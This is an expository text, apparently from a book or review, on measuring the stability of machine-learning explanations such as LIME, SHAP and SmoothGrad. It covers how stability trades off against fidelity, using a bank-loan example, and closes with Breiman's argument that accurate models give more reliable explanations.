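In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) object that the local Lipschitz estimate assumes the model behaves the same way on similar inputs. They trained a small network on artificial data and found neighbouring inputs that got the same label, although for some of them the network's internal activity looked like its activity for the other class. They argue that explanations of such inputs *should* differ.

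Their alternative divides the percentage change in the explanation by one of three things:

- **Relative input stability** divides by the percentage change in the input.
- **Relative representation stability** divides by the percentage change in the network's internal activity.
- **Relative output stability** divides by the change in the model's output scores, before it turns them into probabilities.

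The score is again the largest ratio among neighbours with the same predicted label. Relative output stability penalises a large change in the explanation less when the output also changes a lot. *Local surrogate stability*, which *There is More to Attention* (2025) uses for image models, has a similar aim. It penalises an explanation for changing when the model's behaviour doesn't.

Percentages let testers compare methods whose scores have different sizes, but they give small scores a lot of influence. When the scores change from (0.6, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.5), income's score falls by 67% and the score for debts rises by 400%, for a total distance of 4.06. Nearly all of that distance comes from debts, which mattered less at the start. In the other direction, the distance is only 2.15, so the result depends on which applicant the tester starts from.

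Researchers haven't settled on a single measure of stability. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports maximum sensitivity, the local Lipschitz constant and relative input stability for six network architectures.

### How much explanations change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first explained two classifiers trained on artificial data with two features. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. The researchers then explained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on standard tabular datasets. With ε = 0.1, the search found pairs of nearly identical inputs with very different explanations.

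In a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adding a little random noise to an image barely changed the network's predicted probability but did change the explanations, dramatically for LIME and occlusion. In a search for the worst neighbours of 100 digits, meaning the similar images that made the explanations least stable, every method was significantly affected and LIME most of all. The search allowed 200 tries for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A shorter search is less likely to find the worst case, so the comparison probably understates LIME's instability.

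Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's best-known example is a photograph of a bull mastiff. Their search found an altered version that looks the same to a person, and the network still classified it as a bull mastiff, with a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308. The saliency maps for the two images were very different. The search took too much computation to run on more than a few photographs, so the example shows that nearly identical inputs can get very different explanations, but not how often this happens.

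In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. DeepLIFT scores features by passing differences from a reference image back through the network. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels, out of the usual 256. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards.

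They also searched for changes of the same size that would disrupt the explanation as much as possible without changing the label. These changes disrupted explanations far more than random noise did. In a photograph of a trailer truck, one such change moved the highlighted region from the truck to a cloud above it. Explanations from integrated gradients were the hardest to disrupt.

Explanations that point to training examples have the same weakness. Ghorbani and colleagues studied a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers, using a method that finds the training images with the most influence on a prediction. After an attack, an average of only 2 of the 5 most influential images remained in the top 5.

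The random-noise result is less alarming than it sounds, because two random sets of 1,000 pixels from an image of roughly 50,000 would share only about 2%. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured how far the centre of the highlighted region moved, and found that random noise made little difference to the overall shape of the map. The noise would probably not change what someone concludes from looking at the heatmap, but it would affect conclusions drawn from individual pixels.

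SmoothGrad makes explanations more stable by averaging the maps from noisy copies of an image. Unlike SmoothGrad-Squared, it doesn't square the maps first. The table shows the maximum sensitivity Yeh and colleagues reported for three methods before and after this averaging, with each method's map multiplied by the image. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
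| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.56 → 0.28 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 1.16 → 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 0.93 → 0.48 |
| Guided BackProp | 0.58 → 0.29 | 1.18 → 1.15 | 1.09 → 0.41 |

The averaging cut sensitivity by about half or more on MNIST and ImageNet but hardly at all on CIFAR-10. SmoothGrad also did best in experiments by Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues. They computed explanations for 100 people from each of three datasets on credit, bail and income, using 50 altered copies of each person's data. SmoothGrad beat the other methods by 12.7% on average, but no method was completely stable.

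### Why explanations change

The stability of a gradient explanation depends on the model's curvature. When an input moves by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of the model's second derivatives. A linear model has H = 0, so its gradient never changes. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) describes this geometrically. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the output. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks.

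Explanations are more fragile when a model has many input features. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse a model that applies a curve to a weighted sum of the pixels. The change in its gradient depends on how much the weighted sum changes. If 10,000 pixels have weights of equal size, random changes mostly cancel out, but an attacker who moves every pixel in the direction of its weight gets an effect about 100 times as large (the square root of 10,000). In this simple model, the attack multiplies every pixel's score by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. Only a more complicated network would let an attacker reorder them. The analysis fits their finding that the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than ImageNet photographs. Since the gradients were correct before and after an attack, they attribute the fragility to the network and not to the explanation method.

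LIME makes its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. This can inflate the local Lipschitz estimate without limit. If two runs typically differ by 0.05, then inputs 0.001 apart will give a ratio of about 50, even if the model treats them identically.

LIME's default treatment of tables adds another problem because it sorts each number into a bin. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) points out that two inputs in the same bins get exactly the same explanation, given enough samples, while two inputs on either side of a boundary can get completely different ones, however close they are. If one bin ends at an income of $30,000, applicants earning $29,999 and $30,001 may get different explanations even when the model's predictions for them are nearly the same.

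Some explanations change when an engineer measures an input from a different baseline, even if the model's output stays the same. Suppose the bank's score is twice the applicant's income in tens of thousands of dollars, so an applicant who earns $30,000 scores 2 × 3 = 6. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common way to score features, also gives income an attribution of 2 × 3 = 6. Now suppose the bank subtracts 5 from recorded incomes and adds 10 to the formula to compensate. The applicant's recorded income becomes −2 and the bank's score is still 2 × (−2) + 10 = 6, but income's attribution is now 2 × (−2) = −4.

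In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) subtracted 1 from every pixel of a digit classifier's inputs and adjusted the constants in the first layer of a second copy of the network to cancel the shift, so both networks gave the same output for every image. Plain gradients and Guided BackProp produced identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero did not. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was the darkest value in the data, but not when the shift was a checkerboard pattern, which then appeared in the explanation. SmoothGrad didn't help, because it has the same problem as whatever method it averages.

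Kindermans and colleagues conclude that methods which fail this test are unreliable. But the shift also changes the baseline the digit is compared with, because zero means a black pixel in the original data and a white one in the shifted data. A user who doesn't know which baseline the software uses can't interpret the map.

### Smoother models have more stable explanations

Khan and colleagues define *explainer astuteness* as the probability that two inputs from the data get similar explanations, given that they are within a distance r of each other:

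A = P(‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖, given ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r)

The tester chooses λ, which sets how much change is acceptable. The local Lipschitz estimate measures stability for the worst neighbour of one input, while astuteness measures it for typical pairs across the whole dataset.

Khan and colleagues prove that astuteness depends on how smooth the model is. Suppose a model's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Each SHAP score is an average of differences between two outputs, one with the feature and one without. Moving the input from x to x′ changes each output by at most L‖x − x′‖, so it changes each score by at most 2L‖x − x′‖. Across all d features, the explanation changes by at most 2√d·L‖x − x′‖. They prove the same limit for methods that remove one feature at a time, and half of it for RISE, which averages the model's output over random subsets of the features.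 Many models are smooth only for most pairs of inputs. For these models, the SHAP result needs a further assumption about how the model behaves when some features are missing.

For the bank that scores applicants by the larger of savings and income, L = 1 and d = 2, so the limit is about 2.8. If a missing feature counts as 0, SHAP gives (0.505, 0.495) to one applicant and (0.495, 0.505) to the other. SHAP's ratio is 1, compared with 100 for the gradient.

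SHAP is stable if the model's *output* changes slowly. A model can be smooth in this sense and still have very unstable gradients, because they are stable only if its *slope* changes slowly. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) derives another limit by multiplying the rate at which the output changes with the input by the rate at which the explanation changes with the output. This limit doesn't help with gradients either, because here the gradient flips while the output stays at 1.00.

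Khan and colleagues trained the same four-layer network with a strong limit on L, a weak limit and no limit. With tighter limits, SHAP, RISE and a method that removes single features all gave more stable explanations. The guarantee always held, though it was often very loose. They also compared LIME and SHAP on four benchmark datasets. LIME was more astute on all four for a neural network, but SHAP was more astute on three of the four for logistic regression. Astuteness and relative input stability ranked the two methods the same way in only five of the eight comparisons, hardly better than chance.

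Gradients become stable with enough averaging. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME without bins give the same explanation with unlimited samples. Both methods sample points around the input from a bell curve of width σ. The paper also proves that the Lipschitz ratio of this shared explanation has an upper bound proportional to G/σ, where G is the model's steepest slope.

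With σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad's explanations for the two bank applicants are about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53), and the ratio drops from 100 to 5.6. (The paper gives the limit as G/(2σ), which would be 5 here, so its constant is slightly too small.) But the explanation now describes a wider neighbourhood, so income gets nearly half the attribution even though only savings affects the score at the applicant's exact position.

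Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues tested this on networks that predict bankruptcies and online purchases. For each test case, they generated ten close neighbours and recorded the largest difference in explanations. On average, this difference approached zero as they drew more samples, and about 200 were enough for SmoothGrad. Much of the instability people complain about in LIME may come from binning and too few samples, both of which users can fix.

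### What counts as similar

Every one of these measures needs a definition of similar inputs and a definition of similar explanations, and different choices can give different results.

To measure stability across similar inputs, the tester has to choose how far a changed input can be from the original and whether the model must make the same prediction for both. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, cites definitions of stability that count only input changes that don't affect the prediction. But "the same prediction" may mean the same label or nearly the same probability, and the label can stay the same while the model's confidence falls from 99% to 51%.

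A measure that is too sensitive can make explanations seem less stable than they are, and this problem is clearest with text. A tester replaces words in a review with synonyms, looking for a version with a different explanation. If "excellent" becomes "superb" in both the review and the explanation, a measure that only matches words will count this as a complete change. *Quantifying True Robustness* (2025) proposes giving partial credit for synonyms. According to *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025), some earlier findings that text explanations are unstable may be inaccurate because the measures were too sensitive.

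The choice of explanation method also affects which model looks stable. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* compares three networks that read chest X-rays. InceptionV3 was the most stable with one heatmap method, but with another its score was 17.3% lower and a different network came first. The paper argues that a claim about stability should either hold for several explanation methods or be limited to a named method.

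This is why there is no agreed threshold for "stable enough". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value of their estimate is ideal, and use it only to compare methods. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues attribute to later work by Alvarez-Melis the idea that the ratio should be close to 1. That target seems hard to justify, because the ratio depends on the scale of the inputs. If an engineer rescales pixels from 0–255 to 0–1, the distances between images shrink by a factor of 255, so the ratio for SHAP scores grows by the same factor even though the model and the explanations are unchanged. The right amount of stability also depends on the purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an engineer looking for bugs may want to see every quirk that affected an output, even a fleeting one, while a scientist studying the world wants only what holds throughout a neighbourhood.

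### Measuring randomness separately

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measure stability on a single input, so they don't have to decide which inputs count as similar. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, they run a randomised explanation method many times on that input and look at the spread of each feature's scores. If the scores for two features, such as income and debts, overlap a lot between runs, you can't tell from a single run which one the method ranks higher.

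The separation between two features ranges from 0, when their score distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. An explanation is *k-stable* if k is the largest number of top-ranked features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold, here 0.9. For two bell curves of equal width, the average scores must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart to reach it. If LIME gives income an average score of 0.30 and debts 0.25, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, the separation is 0.88, just below the threshold.

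Conti and colleagues ran LIME, SHAP and DiCE 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets. DiCE bases its explanations on changes that would flip the model's decision. For random forests, SHAP's k was at least as large as LIME's for every case in two of the datasets, and for 74% and 96% of cases in the other two. In the two datasets where it did best, SHAP had enough samples to give practically the same scores every time. DiCE was often no better than random scores.

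A group of features can be reliable even when the order within it isn't. On data about customers who cancel a service, LIME's top six features were clearly separated from the rest in about 60% of cases, but its top four were clearly separated in only about 30%. A user in that situation could report the six without ranking them.

This approach still needs a threshold, and Conti and colleagues say that no value suits every application. It also detects only instability caused by randomness in the explanation method. A plain gradient has no randomness, so it gives the same scores on every run, even at an input where a tiny change would reverse them. But for methods like LIME, a tester can use the spread across runs to see how much of a high Lipschitz estimate is sampling noise. If the scores vary as much between runs on one input as they do between neighbouring inputs, taking more samples is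 the first thing to try.

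## Does stability show that an explanation is faithful?

No, because an explanation can be stable and contain no information about the model. Suppose the bank's software attributes every decision to income, whoever the applicant is and whatever the model does. The explanation never changes, so its local Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity are both zero, the best possible scores. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation is optimal under their sensitivity measure. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) raises the same objection to the Lipschitz estimate, under which an explainer that gives one answer for every input gets a perfect score "no matter how wrong it is".

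This explainer immediately fails a weight-randomisation check. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, reason that if scrambling a layer of the network leaves the explanation unchanged, the method isn't using that layer and can't be faithful. Milder cases are harder to detect. For example, averaging a bad explanation with a constant halves every difference between explanations, which halves the Lipschitz estimate without adding any information about the model.

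### A correct explanation can be unstable

Stability isn't strictly necessary for fidelity either. In the earlier bank example, the score is the larger of savings and income, f = max(a, b), so an applicant at (0.51, 0.50) and another at (0.50, 0.51) both score 0.51.

As before, the gradient flips from (1, 0) for the first applicant to (0, 1) for the second, and the Lipschitz ratio is 100. Both explanations are exactly right despite this instability. If the first applicant saves another 0.001, the score rises from 0.51 to 0.511, but earning another 0.001 leaves it unchanged. For the second applicant, only the extra earnings raise the score.

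Averaging the gradient over a wide enough area gives roughly (0.5, 0.5) for both applicants. This explanation is stable but wrong for both. It implies that an extra 0.001 of savings or of income would add 0.0005 to the score, but for each applicant, one of these increases would add 0.001 and the other would add nothing.

The difference could matter to the applicants. Suppose the bank approves scores of at least 0.60. The smallest change that would get the first applicant a loan is 0.09 more savings, and for the second it is 0.09 more income. Researchers call this kind of explanation a counterfactual, and here it is as unstable as the gradient. If the bank averaged the two pieces of advice, it would tell both applicants to raise savings and income by 0.045 each. The first applicant would then be at (0.555, 0.545), with a score of 0.555, and the bank would refuse them again. Laugel and colleagues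 say it's unclear how much stability to expect from counterfactuals, since they are as local as an explanation can get.

### The assumption behind the test

Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions that researchers rely on, often without stating them, when they test fidelity. Stability tests rely on the *prediction assumption*, which is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if it reasons similarly about them. If this is true, then when two similar inputs have similar outputs but different explanations, at least one of the explanations is wrong.

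The bank's model violates this assumption because it gives two similar applicants the same score for different reasons. The assumption can also fail in the other direction. A model that approves everyone with savings above $10,000 applies the same rule to applicants with $9,999 and $10,001 but reaches opposite decisions.

A linear model applies the same weights to every input, so it is reasonable to require that its gradients never change. The same requirement is reasonable within one linear region of a ReLU network, where a single linear formula produces the output, and among inputs that take the same path through a decision tree. The requirement stops being reasonable at the borders between these regions, where a small change in the input can switch the model to a different formula. Whether a stability test is fair therefore depends on how close the input is to a border, which the tester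 usually doesn't know.

The other two assumptions are also false for some models. The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Comparing explanations across models relies on this assumption. The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. A heatmap can be faithful when this holds. In max(a, b), the effect of savings depends on income, so no single pair of scores can describe the model on both sides of the border.

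### When smoothing improves fidelity

Whether smoothing sacrifices fidelity for stability depends on how large a change the explanation is supposed to predict. The table shows what happens to the first applicant, at (0.51, 0.50), when one feature changes by 0.1.

| Change | Actual change in score | Gradient (1, 0) predicts | Smoothed (0.5, 0.5) predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Savings up 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
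| Savings down 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Income up 0.1 | +0.09 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Income down 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

The infidelity (mean squared error) over these four changes is 0.00405 for the gradient and 0.00205 for the smoothed explanation, so the smoothed explanation is about twice as good by this measure. But the gradient is better for changes smaller than 0.02 and has no error for changes smaller than 0.01.

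Yeh and colleagues prove a general condition under which smoothing helps. When they smooth an explanation as SmoothGrad does, its maximum sensitivity is never higher than the average for the original explanations nearby. For infidelity, their bound is:

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity nearby before smoothing

C₁ is small when the explanations vary much more from one neighbour to the next than the model's behaviour does. C₂ is the error of the averaged explanation divided by the average error of the separate ones. It can't exceed 1, and it is small when the separate errors cancel out. Smoothing is guaranteed to help if the fraction is at most 1. For example, if C₁ is 0.04, the denominator is 0.6, so C₂ must be 0.6 or less. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for values of C₁ up to about 0.71, but the denominator is zero at 0.25 and negative above it, so the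 bound is meaningful only below 0.25.

Smoothing helps when an explanation varies more than the model does. For tiny changes to the bank's model, the gradients vary exactly as much as the model's behaviour, so C₁ is about 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

Smoothing helped in experiments by Yeh and colleagues. On handwritten digits, it reduced the maximum sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. But on ImageNet photographs, it halved the sensitivity of gradients multiplied by the image while only reducing their infidelity from 0.25 to 0.24. The most faithful explanation on ImageNet, with an infidelity of 0.04, was also the least stable, with a sensitivity of 1.33. The researchers had designed this map to minimise infidelity when squares are removed from the image.

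They also tested whether people could use the explanations. Each input was a picture of a bird or frog beside a caption. One network relied only on the picture and another only on the caption, and 16 people had to work out from the explanation which part the network used. Smoothing reduced the infidelity of gradients from 0.55 to 0.38, but people's accuracy only rose from 47% to 50%, no better than guessing. With an explanation designed to predict the effect of removing either half of the input, they were right 88% of the time. The study was small, and that explanation was designed for the question people had to answer. Still, the study shows that smoothing can lower an explanation's infidelity without making it useful.

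### When smoothing makes explanations worse

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, are more pessimistic about smoothing. One of their measures of fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the gradient at each input. By that measure the gradient itself is perfectly faithful, so smoothing can't improve fidelity. More surprisingly, smoothing may not improve stability either.

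In tests of SmoothGrad on simple functions with known gradients, adding more noise made the explanations for a sum of cubes less faithful but no more stable. The gradient of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over random noise with standard deviation δ gives 3x² + 3δ². Every score goes up by the same amount, so the differences between explanations stay the same. For a sum of exponentials, smoothing could make both faithfulness and stability worse, because averaging multiplies every score by e^(δ²/2). With δ = 1, the scores and the differences between them all become 65% larger.

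Tadesse and colleagues say that fidelity and stability are in tension unless the model is linear. An explanation can match the gradient everywhere and also be the same everywhere only if the gradient is constant. They cite Tan and Tian (2023) for evidence of this trade-off in SmoothGrad, where the balance depends on the amount of noise.

Their own method chooses the explanations for many inputs together, and the user sets the penalties for departing from the gradient and for differences between explanations. For the bank's two applicants, equal penalties on the squared distances give explanations of about (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). This reduces the Lipschitz ratio from 100 to 33 but makes the explanations less accurate by a known amount. Unlike SmoothGrad's noise level, these penalties let the user control the trade-off directly.

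*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) studies how grainy a heatmap looks from one pixel to the next, which is a different kind of smoothness from how little it changes between inputs. The paper treats SmoothGrad and similar methods as filters that remove fine detail, and uses the change in graininess to estimate how far the explanation has moved from the original model. For SmoothGrad, this "explanation gap" was 0.104 on a ReLU network trained on a small set of photographs, and 0.005 on a network with the same architecture but with smooth curves in place of the ReLUs' sharp kinks.

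The trade-off is partly built into this measure, because any change in graininess counts as a loss of fidelity. Two maps can also be equally grainy but highlight different pixels, so even a gap of zero, which Guided BackProp had on the smoother network, doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. But the comparison between the two networks suggests that smoothing an explanation distorts it much less when the model is already smooth.

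### Fidelity to a point or to its surroundings

*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) helps to explain why studies of smoothing disagree. Its method, MeTFA, makes several noisy copies of an image and explains each one. For each pixel, it then averages only the scores close to the median, so a few extreme values can't distort the result. This roughly halved the variation in explanations from RISE.

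They measured fidelity by deleting or keeping the highest-scoring pixels, both on the original images and on noisy copies, using the same explanation for each copy. The table gives the results for 1,000 photographs before and after applying MeTFA. Higher numbers are better. ScoreCAM produces heatmaps from a network's internal activity, and IGOS searches for a small region that accounts for the output.

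| Method | Fidelity on original images | Fidelity on noisy copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ScoreCAM | 0.466 → 0.433 | 0.539 → 0.864 |
| RISE | 0.401 → 0.374 | 0.378 → 0.846 |
| IGOS | 0.236 → 0.277 | 0.251 → 0.281 |

For ScoreCAM and RISE, MeTFA made explanations slightly less faithful on the original image and much more faithful on its neighbours. The bank's two applicants showed the same pattern, with the averaged explanation worse for tiny changes and better for large ones. MeTFA improved IGOS explanations on both measures, as it did explanations of a text classifier that detects toxic comments. This is probably because these original explanations contained errors that averaging could cancel, as Yeh and colleagues' theorem requires.

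Gan and colleagues suggest that the original ScoreCAM and RISE explanations may have overfitted to "non-robust features", patterns in the image that a little noise can destroy. But if the network used such a pattern, an explanation that includes it is correct. Leaving it out would help only someone who wants to know how the network treats similar images in general.

The studies disagree mainly because they define fidelity differently. Smoothing can only reduce fidelity to the gradient at one point, although the loss is small for models whose gradient is nearly the same throughout the neighbourhood being averaged. Smoothing often improves fidelity to the model's response to sizeable changes, especially when the original explanation is noisy.

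### Smoothing the model instead

One way to avoid the trade-off is to train a smoother model. Yeh and colleagues report that adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, makes gradient explanations both more stable and more faithful. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) describes models trained to keep their most important features in the same order when the input changes slightly. On three measures of fidelity, explanations of these models scored at least as well as those of other models. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) also reports that more robust text classifiers had more faithful explanations, but does not establish why.

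This is a good approach for someone who hasn't deployed a model yet. It doesn't help an applicant whom the old model has already refused, because the new model's explanation may not give the reason for that refusal.

### The case for stable explanations

An unstable explanation can be correct, but instability is often a warning sign. Suppose both applicants lose 0.1 of their savings. The gradients predict that the first applicant's score will fall by 0.1 and that the second's will stay the same. In fact, the first falls by 0.01 and the second stays the same. The predicted changes differ by 0.1 but the actual changes differ by only 0.01, so at least one prediction must be wrong by 0.045 or more. In this case, the first is wrong by 0.09. Yeh and colleagues argue more generally that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby.

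This is a better argument than the prediction assumption because it compares how the model responds to changes at the two inputs, not just its outputs. It also shows when instability is harmless. If savings fall by only 0.001, the predictions match the actual changes for both applicants.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that robust interpretations tend to be faithful. If a finding about a model holds up across repeated runs, altered inputs and unfamiliar data, it is less likely to be noise and more likely to reflect something the model does. They also hope that robust explanations from different methods will share some insights.

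This seems right, but their standard is much more demanding than a low Lipschitz estimate. To find out whether an interpretation still holds on unfamiliar data, a researcher has to compare it with what the model does there, and that comparison is a test of fidelity. The constant explainer would fail this test even though it would pass a stability test.

Lee and colleagues also say that reproducibility isn't sufficient. They imagine a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor". In its training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or it might detect males, which wouldn't. Both interpretations are reproducible on data like the training data. To choose between them, the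 researcher needs a case where their predictions differ, such as a sentence about a doctor who is clearly a woman.

Stable explanations may also be more useful for certain tasks. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) optimised explanations for particular properties, used simulated users to predict which properties would help with which tasks, and then tested the predictions on real people. Stability was important when people had to answer "what if" questions about changed inputs, while fidelity was important when they had to predict the model's decision or check whether it had relied on a forbidden feature.

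Tadesse and colleagues suggest that "what if" questions require people to extrapolate to new cases, so an explanation that captures broad trends may work better than one that captures every local detail. This is also true in the bank example. If the first applicant's savings fell by 0.1, the gradient's prediction would be off by 0.09 and the smoothed explanation's by 0.04. But if a regulator has banned the use of income and an auditor asks whether a slightly different income would have changed this applicant's score, the smoothed explanation wrongly implies that it would. The parts of an explanation that stay the same across a neighbourhood are therefore more useful for understanding the model's general behaviour, but smoothing can mislead someone investigating a single decision.

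### Counting only inputs with similar outputs

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose changing the definition of similar inputs. They argue that weaknesses in the model shouldn't count against an explanation method in a stability test. Two images that look alike to a person may not be alike to the network. When the researchers added random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel of an image, the network misclassified about half of the altered copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%.

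They count two inputs as similar only if the inputs are close together *and* the network's raw scores for the predicted class are close. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average distance between the explanations of such inputs. They train a separate image generator for each image they want to test, in order to find enough similar inputs.

They then compared networks trained properly with networks trained for only one or two passes through the data. On handwritten digits, the properly trained network was 99% accurate and the other was 69% accurate. An older sensitivity measure ranked explanation methods differently for the good and bad networks. Integrated gradients came last on the good CIFAR-10 network but fourth on the bad one. The new measure gave the same ranking for both networks on all three datasets.

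Consistent rankings are useful for judging a method separately from the model, but they don't show that the highest-ranked methods are faithful, since a constant explanation would get a perfect score for stability. SmoothGrad came second for stability and last for fidelity, which led Kiourti and colleagues to ask whether there is a trade-off between the two.

The new definition doesn't solve the problem with max(a, b) either. The two applicants have identical scores, so they count as similar, and the gradient gets a worse stability score for explaining both correctly. In practice, the definition is also looser than it sounds, because Kiourti and colleagues allow a large difference in raw scores and mainly require the label to stay the same. The definition removes some unfair comparisons but still relies on the assumption that similar outputs come from similar reasoning.

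### What to do when an explanation is unstable

A failed stability test is a reason to examine the model as well as the explanation method. Laugel and colleagues give an example in which three neighbouring inputs have very different counterfactual explanations, even though the explanation method works correctly. Two of the explanations differ because the inputs are closest to different parts of the model's decision boundary. The third differs because the boundary has an odd shape there, which suggests a flaw in the classifier.

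If the method involves randomness, the tester should first rule out sampling noise. The tester should then make the changes that the explanations disagree about and run the model. In the bank example, the tester would give both applicants slightly more savings. If only the first applicant's score rises, the explanations are right and the model treats the two applicants differently. If both scores rise by the same amount, at least one explanation is wrong.

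When the explanations are right, someone still has to decide whether the model should behave that way. The bank may have intended to count whichever of savings and income is larger. But if the switch is an unintended result of a quirk in the training data, the instability exposes a fault in the model that a smoothed explanation could have hidden.

The bank can also keep using an explanation method that fails in one place. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest assessing fidelity separately for different regions of the input space, so that people can use a method where it works. Here, the gradient is a good guide for applicants whose savings and income are far apart. For applicants whose savings and income are nearly equal, the bank could give the rule itself, which is that the score is the larger of the two.

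## Why would accurate predictions lend confidence to an explanation?

Fidelity and stability concern how an explanation relates to the bank's model. Neither can show whether people with low savings really are worse at repaying loans. People who want to draw that kind of conclusion often appeal to the model's accuracy, with an argument like this:

- The explanation matches the model: low savings lead the model to predict missed payments.
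- The model matches the world: its predictions about who will repay are usually right.
- Therefore, low savings have something to do with missed payments.

Accurate predictions do not conclusively show that an explanation describes how a model works. Tests of fidelity and accuracy mostly compare outputs, and two systems can give similar outputs while working differently.

Accuracy is also evidence only that the model matches the world. It is a property of the model, so it stays the same no matter how the model is explained. If the bank's model is right 95% of the time, it is still right 95% of the time whether the bank's software explains each decision correctly or attributes all of them to income.

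### Breiman's case for accurate models

The argument goes back to Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Most statisticians at the time chose a simple equation, fitted it to the data and drew conclusions from its weights. Breiman objected that such conclusions are about "the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism", and may be wrong if the model imitates nature badly. He proposed testing how well a model imitates nature by giving both the same case and comparing their outputs. He advised finding the model that predicts best, even if nobody can interpret it, and only then working out what it has learned.

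Breiman's main example uses the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Each record has 19 variables, which he refers to by number.

| Method | Error on held-out patients | Variables ranked highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict that everyone survives | 20.6% | none |
| Logistic regression | 17.4% | 7 and 11 |
| Random forest | 12.3% | 12 and 17 |

Breiman then checked the rankings. Logistic regression with only variables 7 and 11 had an error of 22.9%, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives. A random forest with only variable 12 had an error of 14.3%, and so did one with only variable 17. Using both variables was no better, because they are highly correlated. Breiman concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the process behind the data.

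The example is good evidence that the logistic regression's ranking was a poor guide to what predicts death. But the dataset is small, and the gap between the two methods is about 8 patients out of 155. Logistic regression also had a lower error with variable 12 alone (15.7%) than with all 19 variables, probably partly because 155 patients were too few to estimate 19 weights well. So the kind of model may not have been the main problem.

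Breiman's checks also compare predictions only with other predictions, so they can't show that variable 12 affects anyone's survival. The doctor behind the study had also wanted to understand the medical basis of hepatitis. In a reply published with the article, Brad Efron, whose earlier analysis of these records Breiman had criticised, asked in what sense any of these variables was "important". In another reply, David Cox noted that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how cancer rates would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. A model's accuracy on existing records may not help much in judging such predictions.

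In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) turned the argument into a framework with two sources of error. The model may misrepresent the relationships in the data, which lowers *predictive accuracy*, and the explanation may misrepresent the model, which lowers *descriptive accuracy*, their term for fidelity. They advise maximising both, and warn that average accuracy can hide large errors for one group. For example, predicting that every hepatitis patient survives is right 79.4% of the time but wrong about every death.

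### How the errors add up

For an explanation that makes predictions of its own, such as a surrogate model, the argument has an exact version. Let y be the outcome, f the model's prediction and g the surrogate's. The surrogate's error is the sum of two differences:

g − y = (g − f) + (f − y)

Suppose the surrogate is within e of the model and the model is within d of the outcome, where each distance is the square root of the average squared difference over the same population of inputs. Then, by the triangle inequality, the surrogate is within e + d of the outcome.

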